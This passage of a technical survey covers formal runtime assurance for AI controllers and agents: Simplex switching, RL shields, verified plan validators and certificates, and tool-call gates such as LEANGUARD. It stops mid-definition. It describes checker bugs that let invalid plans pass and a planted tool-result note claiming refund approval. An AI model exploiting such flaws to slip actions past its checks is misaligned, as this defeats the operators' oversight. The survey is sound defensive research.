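A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. The Simplex architecture, which Sha recommends for such cases, instead checks the state the command would lead to. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup and a decision module that switches between them.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of recoverable states. Every state in R satisfies the safety constraints, and once the system is in R, the backup controller keeps it there, so R is an inductive invariant for the backup. The system never leaves R because the decision module accepts a command only if the next state will still be in R, and otherwise the backup takes over from the current state, which is also in R.

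Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the high-performance controller could also be a human pilot or a neural network.

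Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the Simplex architecture on a real pendulum that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network balances the pendulum, and a classical linear controller serves as the backup. The state x consists of four numbers, and the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 approximates the region from which the backup can recover. The monitor switches to the backup when the state leaves the ellipsoid. To prevent rapid switching, it returns control to the network only once xᵀPx has fallen below 0.1. It also checks whether the network's output arrives on time. In 10,000 samples, the slowest response took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

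Nesti and colleagues admit a gap in the guarantee. Their monitor checks the present state but doesn't predict the next one, so a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They skipped the prediction because time was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested the ellipsoid by sampling points on its boundary. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean that the safety of the real pendulum rests on experiments rather than a proof.

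Finding the recoverable region is often the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that it limits how good a safe switching rule can be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace the advance proof of the backup, so the backup can be hard to verify.

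### Computing a shield by solving a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the safe region automatically for systems with finitely many abstract states. The engineer supplies a safety automaton and an abstraction of the environment. The automaton is a small state machine that tracks what the system does and enters an error state when the system breaks a rule. The abstraction lists what could happen after each action.

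Together these define a game. A position consists of the automaton's state and the abstract state of the environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits, and the agent wins if play never reaches an error. To find the winning region W, a program starts with the set W₀ of all positions without an error and repeatedly applies

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for some action a, every possible successor of g under a is in Wᵢ}.

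W is what remains when the set stops shrinking. The shield allows an action only if every possible successor is in W. Each position in W has at least one such action, so the agent always has an allowed move.

One example is a grid with a single row of five cells. Cells 2, 3 and 4 are hot, and the robot may spend at most three consecutive steps in hot cells. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. A door between cells 4 and 5 may be open or shut at any moment, and a robot that pushes against a shut door stays where it is. The automaton counts consecutive hot steps, so a position is a pair (cell, count). Eleven positions contain no error: (1,0), (5,0) and the nine combinations of a hot cell with a count from 1 to 3.

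The first round removes (3,3) and (4,3). From (3,3), every move leads to a fourth hot step. From (4,3), the robot escapes only if the door is open. Position (2,3) remains because the robot can step left into cell 1. The second round removes (4,2), since moving left leads to (3,3), while staying or meeting a shut door leads to (4,3). The third round removes nothing, which leaves eight winning positions. The table shows what the shield allows a robot that starts in cell 1, and how this changes if the door is always open in the abstraction.

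| Position (cell, count) | Door may be shut | Door always open |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | stay, right | stay, right |
| (2,1) | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| (2,2) | left, stay | left, stay |
| (2,3) | left | left |
| (3,2) | left | left, right |
| (4,3) | never reached | right |

If the door might be shut, the shield turns the robot back at cell 3. Entering cell 4 wouldn't itself break a rule, but the robot might then be unable to leave in time. If the door is always open, the robot can cross as long as it doesn't pause on the way.

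Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger case, a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The game has 602 positions, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. They prove that such shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards, and the second method also works for a network that has finished training.

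Computing the shields took two seconds or less in the experiments where the paper gives a time. In a driving simulation, an unshielded network was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and this did not change the network's performance. The network received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need an observation mapping to supply those values.

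### Deriving a shield from the network

A finite abstraction of a continuous system is often either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by working with the system's equations. Like VIPER, their method copies the network into a program, but the network stays in control. It works as follows:

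1. The user supplies the form of the program. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, this could be P(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω. A random search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ until the program's actions are close to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. In the paper's example it finds P = −12.05η − 5.87ω.
2. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases when the program acts. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant φ.
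3. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method picks one starting state and halves the range around it until a proof succeeds. It then picks a starting state that no proof covers yet and repeats the process. The final program has one branch for each proved region.
4. At run time, the shield predicts the state s′ that would follow the network's action. If s′ is in φ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action.

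For one oscillator, the first proof did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the method added a second branch. Together the two branches are safe from every starting state, though neither is on its own. The procedure may run forever on some problems, although it finished on all 15 tasks in the paper.

Zhu and colleagues simulated each task 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or five million decisions per task. In seven tasks the unshielded network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight the network failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The table gives a selection, and its last two columns show the average number of steps the system took to settle.

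| Task | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Added running time | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
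| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program in all 15 tasks, by a factor of up to 3.5, which is the paper's best evidence for keeping the network. The shield added 2% to 10% to the running time, except for the oscillator, where it overruled 1.9% of all decisions. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. In the platoon, the network often repeated an unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield intervened several times in a row.

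A more flexible invariant can reduce interventions, but it can also slow the system down because the shield evaluates it at every step. In a separate test on the self-driving task, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4% but increased the running time added by the shield from 7% to 27%.

The proofs also depend on approximating the pendulum's equations with polynomials and advancing time in steps of 0.01 seconds. The tests were simulations, so they show little about how a real pendulum would behave.

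### Updating the shield while the network learns

A network in training tries unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, so it needs a shield even more than a finished network does. A fixed shield can be so cautious that it keeps the network from learning better behaviour. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, which improves the shield during training. Its policy is

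h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Here f is the network, g is a verified program made of linear pieces, and φ is an inductive invariant for g. P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in the worst case. Training starts with a safe program written by hand, and each round has three steps:

- **Lift:** train a network to imitate the current program, and combine the two in the formula above.
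- **Update:** improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The program and its invariant don't change, so the combined policy remains safe.
- **Project:** find a new program close to the improved policy, and prove an invariant for it. To do this, REVEL splits a region of the state space in two and fits a linear rule in each part, considering only rules that it can prove safe.

REVEL never has to verify the network. This was essential in 2020 because the leading verifiers could not verify any of the paper's networks within half an hour.

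Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with three alternatives on ten control tasks. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG, a standard learning method, or better on seven tasks. It beat CPO, a method designed for safe exploration, on four tasks and did slightly worse on two. It also beat a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rules in eight of the ten tasks, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run on the pendulum. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations over a bounded period, provided the worst-case model is right.

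On the eight tasks with more complicated safety rules, updating the shield took an average of 87% of REVEL's training time. For one task, this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for updating the network. The researchers wrote the worst-case models by hand, and REVEL does not revise them as it learns.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

Suppose an engineer models the door in the five-cell example as always open, but it jams. The shield lets the robot enter cell 4 on its third hot step, which is safe according to the model, and the robot is trapped. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game automatically once an observation contradicts the abstraction, so the theorem is still true but gives no safety guarantee from that point on.

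Engineers can compute a new shield when a system changes, but they have to know what changed and put it in the equations. When Zhu and colleagues made their pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the old network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures and took 581 seconds to compute, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates. It then observes the result and discards any candidate that the result contradicts. They prove that the agent stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate and, at every step, at least one action is safe under all remaining candidates. This holds because observations never contradict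 the accurate model, so it stays in the set and every action the agent takes is safe under it.

They tested this on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplies the car's acceleration. The agent had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 crashes under one of their earlier methods.

This works well for uncertainty that engineers can describe in advance, such as an unknown weight or braking force, but it doesn't help with a possibility that nobody included. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but leaves fewer permitted actions. The agent may also have no safe way to find out which candidate is right. In the five-cell example, suppose the candidates are "always open" and "always shut". A robot in cell 5 can safely test the door by pushing it, but a robot in cell 1 can't, because it would be trapped in cell 4 if the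 door were shut. Fulton and Platzer's proof that the agent eventually discards every wrong model therefore assumes that a safe test is available in every state.

A newer approach learns the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded transitions to compute a range for each unknown probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst values within those ranges. With more data, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more actions. In the paper's experiments, an existing type of shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact sometimes violated the safety requirement. The confidence level covers only sampling error, so if the data come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant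 Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) similarly lets a shield grow during training only after the larger version passes a test on separate data.

### Shields that allow a small risk

In many systems every action carries some risk, so a shield that tolerates none would block almost every action. A common alternative blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that these shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety, because the risks of the actions they allow can add up to an unacceptable total.

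They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that stays within it. For example, a coin toss might send a robot to room 1 or room 2, where each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision depends only on which room the robot is in, so to guarantee the limit it has to forbid the fatal action in at least one room. This blocks the policy that takes the fatal action only in that room, even though that policy is within the limit.

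Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield is safe and allows every safe policy. The two results are compatible because their agent must also assign a risk budget to each room before the coin toss, and the average budget may not exceed 50%. An agent that assigns 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2 may then take the fatal action in room 1 only. An existing network would need extra software to assign such budgets.

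Heck and colleagues instead build shields that start out cautious and become much less restrictive as they process records of past behaviour. These shields guarantee the limit, but they can need very large records.

### Hidden states and language-model agents

All these shields need information about the part of the current state that matters for safety. If a sensor can't distinguish two states, the shield has to choose an action that is safe in both. With several robots, each may also have to act without access to the others' observations. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own shield for this situation. In its simulations, the better of two designs avoided all collisions, and the agents still reached their targets at a high rate.

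*ProbGuard* (2025) monitors language-model agents at run time and uses probabilistic predictions to warn of violations before they happen. Such a prediction is weaker than a winning region, which excludes every path to failure in the model of the environment. Computing a winning region for a language-model agent would require a list of everything that could follow each action. An engineer can write that list for a robot in a corridor, but hardly for an agent that reads email and uses other companies' services. Shielding a small part of the task that has a few known states is more realistic. For example, a tool-call gate can enforce a rule that depends on whether a customer has confirmed a refund.

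## Proofs about plans before they are carried out

A shield for a language-model agent would need a list of everything that could follow each action. Planning researchers have worked with such lists for decades, though only for small, well-described parts of the world. If an agent writes a complete plan first, a program can use the list to check the plan step by step and reject a bad one before the agent acts.

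The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers created mainly for the planning competitions of 1998 and 2000, according to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain describes the available actions, and the problem gives the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, sets out the standard definitions. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true, and any fact missing from the set is false. Each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it adds, add(a), and a set it deletes, del(a). The agent can take the action if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

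s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is valid if the agent can take each action when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

### Checking a three-step plan by hand

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a care robot visits patients and brings them water. In a simplified version, the robot starts in the kitchen with its hand empty, and a glass of water is there too. The goal is "water in room 12".

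| Step | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the water | Robot in kitchen, water in kitchen, hand empty | Water in kitchen, hand empty | Holding water | Robot in kitchen, holding water |
| 2. Go to room 12 | Robot in kitchen | Robot in kitchen | Robot in room 12 | Robot in room 12, holding water |
| 3. Put the water down | Robot in room 12, holding water | Holding water | Water in room 12, hand empty | Robot in room 12, water in room 12, hand empty |

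Each action's preconditions hold when the action begins, and the last state contains the goal, so the plan is valid. If the robot went to room 12 first, it could not take the water, because "robot in kitchen" would no longer be true.

The table proves that one plan works in one model. Someone who relies on a program to check thousands of plans will also want a proof that the program never accepts an invalid plan. Proving a planner correct is harder, because a planner must also be right when it reports that no plan exists.

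### A validator with a correctness proof

Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL, written in C++. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, built an alternative with the proof assistant Isabelle. They first defined a valid plan in ordinary mathematical terms, without worrying about whether a computer could run the definition. They then replaced the abstract sets with efficient algorithms and data structures, proved that the answers stay the same, and used Isabelle to generate the program. Their theorem covers every problem P and every plan π:

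*The validator accepts π for P if and only if P is well formed and π is a valid plan for P.*

To rely on this theorem, a reader has to trust Isabelle's small kernel and agree with the definition of a valid plan. That definition takes 50 lines, while the corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL, a Lisp validator whose author wanted it to follow the PDDL definitions closely. The comparison is rough because the three tools support somewhat different features. Abdulaziz and Lammich also checked the definition by proving several theorems about it, for example that a plan with correctly typed actions never produces a malformed state. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the command-line interface that displays the verdict.

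When the researchers compared the three validators, VAL crashed on 111 competition instances. A more serious fault is that VAL confuses two different facts if their names spell the same string when joined. If an action requires P(OA, OB), for example, VAL will accept P(O, AOB) instead. The researchers used this to construct incorrect plans that VAL reports as valid. VAL also sometimes rejects a valid plan if one of its actions has no preconditions, and INVAL can run forever on circular type definitions. None of these logical errors had shown up on the competition problems. For an AI agent, object names might come from customers or from files on a server, so someone could cause such a collision deliberately.

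The verified validator was about as fast as VAL on most problems and never took more than five seconds, whereas INVAL took up to 51.

Real actions also take time and can overlap. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, verified a validator for plans with such actions. It splits each action into a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between. For example, a lift's door must stay closed for the whole journey. Whenever an action starts or ends, the validator checks its preconditions and the conditions of all actions still under way. It also rejects simultaneous changes that interfere with each other, such as one action deleting a fact that another needs.

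VAL requires the user to specify a minimum time gap between such actions and rejects valid plans if the gap is too large. The verified validator uses exact fractions and needs no fixed gap. It agreed with VAL on every test plan and never took more than a second, although it was always slower than VAL.

### A planner with a correctness proof

A validator can catch a planner's invalid plans, but it has nothing to check when the planner reports that there is no plan. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, therefore verified the central part of a planner. It translates the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula has a variable v(t) for each fact v at time t, and a variable a(t) for taking action a at time t. Besides fixing the starting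 facts and the goal, it contains these constraints for every step:

- a(t) → v(t), for each fact v that action a requires.
- a(t) → v(t+1), for each fact v that a adds.
- a(t) → ¬v(t+1), for each fact v that a deletes.
- If v changes from false to true between t and t+1, some action that adds v happens at t. A similar rule applies to facts that become false.

Without the last rule, the solver could make the water appear in room 12 for no reason. Several actions may share a time step, and further constraints stop them from interfering with each other.

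Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle that if a valid plan of at most h steps exists, the SAT formula encoding the problem has a solution, and that any solution their program decodes gives a valid plan. Concluding that a problem has no plan of any length also requires a correct SAT solver and an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan. Other researchers had already verified a SAT solver, and Abdulaziz and colleagues had verified methods for computing such bounds.

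They then used their encoder to test Madagascar, an established planner of the same kind. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution even though a plan within the limit existed. But the verified encoder often ran out of memory. In a set of transport problems, the SAT solver found solutions for 2 of the verified encoder's formulas, compared with 78 of Madagascar's.

### Proving that no plan exists

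Another approach leaves the planner unverified but has it produce evidence for its claim. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states S with three properties:

- S contains the starting state.
- S contains no state that satisfies the goal.
- Any action taken from a state in S leads to another state in S.

S is an inductive invariant, so the agent can never leave it or reach the goal. Such a set exists for every unsolvable problem, because the set of all reachable states has these properties.

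Suppose room 15 is locked and the model of the care home contains no action for entering it. To prove that the robot cannot bring water there, let S be the set of all states in which neither the robot nor the water is in room 15. The starting state is in S. No action leads out of S, because no action adds "robot in room 15" and the robot would have to be there already to put the water down. Every state reachable in the model is therefore in S, so no plan can bring water to room 15.

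S may contain an enormous number of states, but the formula "robot not in room 15 and water not in room 15" describes all of them. Eriksson and colleagues prove that if the formula is in one of several standard formats, a checker can verify such a certificate in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the problem. However, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that in the worst case a certificate is exponentially larger than the planning problem, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

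These certificates could be useful for AI safety because an engineer can make a forbidden state the "goal". A certificate then proves that no sequence of the modelled actions reaches that state. This covers every plan the agent could write, so no one has to check each plan for that property. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to costs. Its certificates include the cost so far in the invariant and prove that every plan costs at least a given amount.

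Certificate checkers can have bugs too. Nicodemus found one in Helve, a C++ program that checks a more flexible kind of certificate. One of its rules requires one set of actions to be contained in another, but the code loaded the second set twice and compared it with itself, so the check always passed. In principle, someone could use this bug to "prove" unsolvable any problem whose starting state does not already satisfy the goal, though they would have to adapt the false proof to each problem. Nicodemus found the bug while writing a verified checker in Lean. That checker was still unfinished when he completed his thesis. The project's page, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, describes it as implemented and verified.

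Wang and Abdulaziz handle actions with durations. They translate the planning problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and they verified the translation in Isabelle. An unverified model checker does the search and produces a certificate, which a verified program checks. A bug in the model checker can make the process fail but cannot make it certify a false result. The guarantee has limits, such as requiring numeric quantities to be integers. It also depends on an unverified program for "grounding", which turns a general action such as "go from x to y" into specific ones such as "go from the kitchen to room 12".

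In a 2026 revision, Wang and Abdulaziz added numeric quantities such as battery levels. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines of Isabelle code for this extension. People still need to read the definitions and the final theorem to know what the proof covers. If verification keeps getting cheaper, its cost will be a weaker excuse for using unverified planning tools.

### Plans written by language models

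A validator can check a language model's plans as easily as any others. In LLM-Modulo, a design that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model suggests a plan and external checkers look for errors. The language model receives the errors they find and tries again, until the checkers accept a plan or the attempts run out. If the validator is correct, any plan it accepts is valid in the given model of the world, however bad the language model is at planning. A weaker planner will need more attempts or fail to find a plan.

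The loop also makes errors in the validator more dangerous. It keeps generating plans until one passes, so an invalid plan that the validator accepts because of a bug will end the search.

A plan can also reach its goal in an unacceptable way. Suppose the care home requires the robot to knock before entering room 12 and to stay out while the patient is resting. In temporal logic these rules are:

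- ¬in(robot, room 12) **W** knocked(room 12)
- **G** ¬(in(robot, room 12) ∧ resting(room 12))

**W** means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. **G** means "always". A program checks the rules against the starting state and the three later states in the table. The plan breaks the first rule when the robot enters room 12 without knocking. If "resting" is among the starting facts, the same step also breaks the second rule. The program can report this step to the language model, which can then add a knock and a wait.

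VeriPlan, a 2025 system for people without training in formal methods, translates a user's rules from English into temporal logic and uses a model checker to test the language model's plan against them. A wrong translation would lead it to check the wrong rule. The model checker and the code that prepares its input also become part of the trusted computing base. Abdulaziz and Koller raise the same objection to an earlier method that translated both the planning problem and the plan into temporal logic.

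Bensalem and colleagues describe two systems for robots, RoboGuard and Safety Chip, that use information about the surroundings to turn general rules into temporal-logic constraints on particular actions. They consider these constraints insufficient because satisfying them does not establish whether the robot should be operating in its current surroundings at all.

### When the plan is a program

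Many robot systems ask a language model for code instead of a list of actions, an approach known as "code as policies". A program can contain branches and loops, so running through one sequence of states is no longer enough. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, combine several checks in a system called NESYRO:

1. A language model reads the instruction and the current observations. It writes a task specification and then Python code that calls the robot's skills, such as opening a drawer.
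2. An SMT solver checks the code against the specification. If the check fails, the model receives the errors and rewrites the code.
3. The system gives each skill a confidence score, which is the product of two numbers. One is the language model's estimate of how plausible the skill is in this situation. The other is 1 if a PDDL planner can find a plan that includes the skill, given what the robot has observed, and 0 otherwise.
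4. If the score is below a threshold, the model writes a short "probe" program to collect the missing information, for instance whether a drawer is locked. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs. The model then rewrites the code for the uncertain skill.

Ahn and colleagues tested NESYRO in simulation and on a real robot arm, in tasks that began with some information missing. It improved the success rate by 46.2% over the original Code as Policies method, which is a useful gain. On the real arm, it could execute over 86.8% of the actions relevant to the task, leaving up to about one in eight that it could not.

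The probes address a weakness of ordinary plan validation. PDDL treats any unlisted fact as false, so if nobody has looked at the drawer, "drawer locked" counts as false and the plan to open it is valid. If the engineer had named the fact "drawer unlocked" instead, the same missing observation would have made the plan invalid. NESYRO has the robot check whether the drawer is locked.

The SMT check gives weaker assurance than it may seem to, because the same language model writes both the specification and the code. If the model overlooks the rest period in the instruction, the rule may be missing from both, and the solver will correctly report that they agree. A person would have to write or at least review the specification for the proof to be much evidence that the code does what the user wanted. The confidence score is not a proof, since one of its factors is a language model's estimate.

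### Verifying the agent that chooses the plans

Long before language models could write usable plans, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues developed a way to verify the decisions of autonomous robots. They separate the high-level decisions from the rest of the control system and assign them to a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and rules for choosing what to do. A model checker runs the program with every combination of incoming beliefs the engineers specified, and checks its choices in each case.

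For the care robot, verification could prove that the agent never decides to enter a room while it believes the patient there is resting. The proof would cover every decision about entering rooms, including those made after a change of plan, whereas a validator checks one plan at a time. But it would cover only what the agent decides given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. If a motion sensor wrongly reports that a sleeping patient is up, the robot will go in and wake them, even though its decision was correct given what it believed. Engineers have to test the sensors separately, because no analysis of the agent's program can show whether the patient is asleep.

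A language model has no comparable list of beliefs and rules for a model checker to examine. It could still supply beliefs or suggest plans to a rational agent, provided the verified program makes the final choice. The proof would then hold no matter how unreliable the language model was, but the agent might act on false beliefs much more often.

### When the world doesn't follow the plan

A valid plan reaches its goal if the starting facts are true, every action has exactly the effects in the model, and nothing else changes the relevant facts. In a care home, any of these assumptions could fail.

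Suppose the glass slips out of the robot's hand in step 1. If the robot continues regardless, it will arrive in room 12 with no water. It can detect the problem earlier by working out in advance which facts the rest of the plan depends on. Let Nᵢ be the facts needed after step i. The last of these sets is the goal, and for a valid plan the others follow by working backwards:

Nᵢ₋₁ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Nᵢ \ add(aᵢ)).

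After step 1, the robot needs "robot in kitchen" and "holding water" to be true. If it compares these with its sensor readings, it will notice the missing glass before it leaves the kitchen. As long as all the needed facts are true, the rest of the plan is still valid, even if other facts have changed.

This check can't detect an effect that the model omits. Suppose the robot's motor wakes the patient in room 12, but the model has no fact for "patient awake". The robot completes the plan with every expected fact in place, and neither the validator nor the comparison with the sensors reports a problem. A certificate of unsolvability has the same weakness. The proof that water cannot reach room 15 covers only the robot's actions, so it doesn't rule out a nurse unlocking the door and carrying a glass in.

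Bensalem and colleagues argue that some safety questions can't be answered before execution because the necessary information doesn't exist yet. In their full example, a robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A check before it sets out can confirm that the plan follows the instructions and the rules. Only later observations can show that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, or that the corridor to room 12 is dimly lit and the robot must drive slowly. Its speed then has to be checked continuously while it moves.

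They therefore propose separate checks at these three stages, each with a probability that its guarantee holds. If each probability is at least 0.99, all three guarantees hold with a probability of at least 0.97, even if the failures are related. Estimating the individual probabilities is an open problem, since an agent's runs are not independent samples from a fixed distribution. They claim that any adequate design needs three stages, but they allow one component to contain all of them. Their argument therefore supports checking again when new information arrives more strongly than it supports any particular division of the software.

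If room 12 turns out to be inaccessible, the agent may write a new plan, which the proof about the old plan does not cover. Validating the new plan from the current state would help, but it may not be enough for rules that depend on the past. Suppose a patient may have only one glass of water before an operation. The robot delivers a glass, loses its record of the delivery and makes a new plan to bring one. Each plan contains a single delivery and passes the check, but the patient receives two glasses.

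To prevent this, the starting state of the new plan must include the relevant history, which here is the number of glasses already delivered. The shield in the five-cell example did the same by counting consecutive steps in hot cells. The count must come from a reliable record of completed actions, not from the agent's own summary. A gate that checks every call at run time is a good place to keep this record.

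## Proofs about the rules that admit or refuse tool calls

Gating tool calls is easier than validating plans, because a gate checks one call at a time and does not have to predict the outcome of a whole plan. Which bad calls it can catch depends on its input, which may be only the call itself or may also include the store's database and the conversation history.

### What a check can consult

The simplest check uses a typed schema, which lists the arguments a tool accepts and the form each must take. The schema for a refund tool might require an order number and a payment method identifier. Software can then reject a call that names a nonexistent tool, omits the order number or puts a sentence where the identifier belongs. A refund to gift card G from the earlier example still passes because the card's identifier is well-formed, even though the card is not on the customer's account.

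A contract adds conditions that must hold before and after the call. The notation {P} t {Q}, from Tony Hoare's 1969 work on proving programs correct, means that if the precondition P holds when t starts, the postcondition Q holds when t finishes. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool such a contract and checks it at run time. The system keeps a table of facts, each with a name, a value and a type. A tool may run only if the table satisfies P, and its result enters the table only if that result satisfies Q.

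In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the contract requires a temperature, a description and a humidity reading. The first weather service returns 72 degrees and "sunny" but no humidity, so the system discards the result and calls a second service, which supplies all three. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real online services, the contracts rejected 17.6% of tool calls before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards, for a total of 29.4%. Just over half of the rejections after a tool ran were empty results from services that had reported success.

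A postcondition is less helpful for a payment, because the money has already been sent by the time the check runs. If the payment service's reply lacked a required field, ToolGate's procedure would discard the reply and try another tool, and the customer might receive the money twice. The paper sketches a soundness theorem, but it shows only that the table of facts stays well-formed and consistent as long as the contracts are sound.

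ToolGate initially fills the table from the user's request and its context, so card G could end up there just because the customer mentioned it. To apply the store's actual rule, the gate has to look up the order and the profile in the store's database.

Some rules also depend on earlier events, such as whether the customer agreed to this particular refund. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that the rules in Progent, a system that checks tool calls and their arguments at run time, apply to single calls and not to sequences. As Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out, a transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. The call alone reveals neither problem. They write such rules in a temporal logic that can refer to particular objects, for example:

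□ ∀o. (delete(o) → ◆ approved(o))

Here □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier time". Before the agent deletes an object, someone must have approved the deletion of that same object. The rule depends on an accurate record of approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found that the logs in current agent benchmarks rarely record approvals, and the rule flags every deletion in logs without them.

### How LEANGUARD decides on a call

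Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate that checks the form of a call, the state of the database and the history together. They wrote it in Lean 4, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so their proofs are about the same code that makes the decisions. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The surrounding software intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
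2. An adapter, which is trusted code written for each domain, takes a snapshot of the database and derives the relevant facts, such as who owns the order.
3. LEANGUARD evaluates its rules on the call, these facts and a journal of earlier events.
4. If the rules admit the call, LEANGUARD enters a reservation in the journal and then runs the tool. Afterwards it records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.

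The reservation is useful when a payment service times out. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, and it may well try again. Because the first attempt is still in the journal, a rule that allows one refund per order blocks a second. Text that tools return never counts as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has approved a refund does not satisfy any rule.

There are three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of calls, a requirement is a condition that a call must meet, and a prohibition blocks a call outright. Let c = (a, o, H) be the proposed call a, the facts o from the adapter and the journal H. The decision D is then

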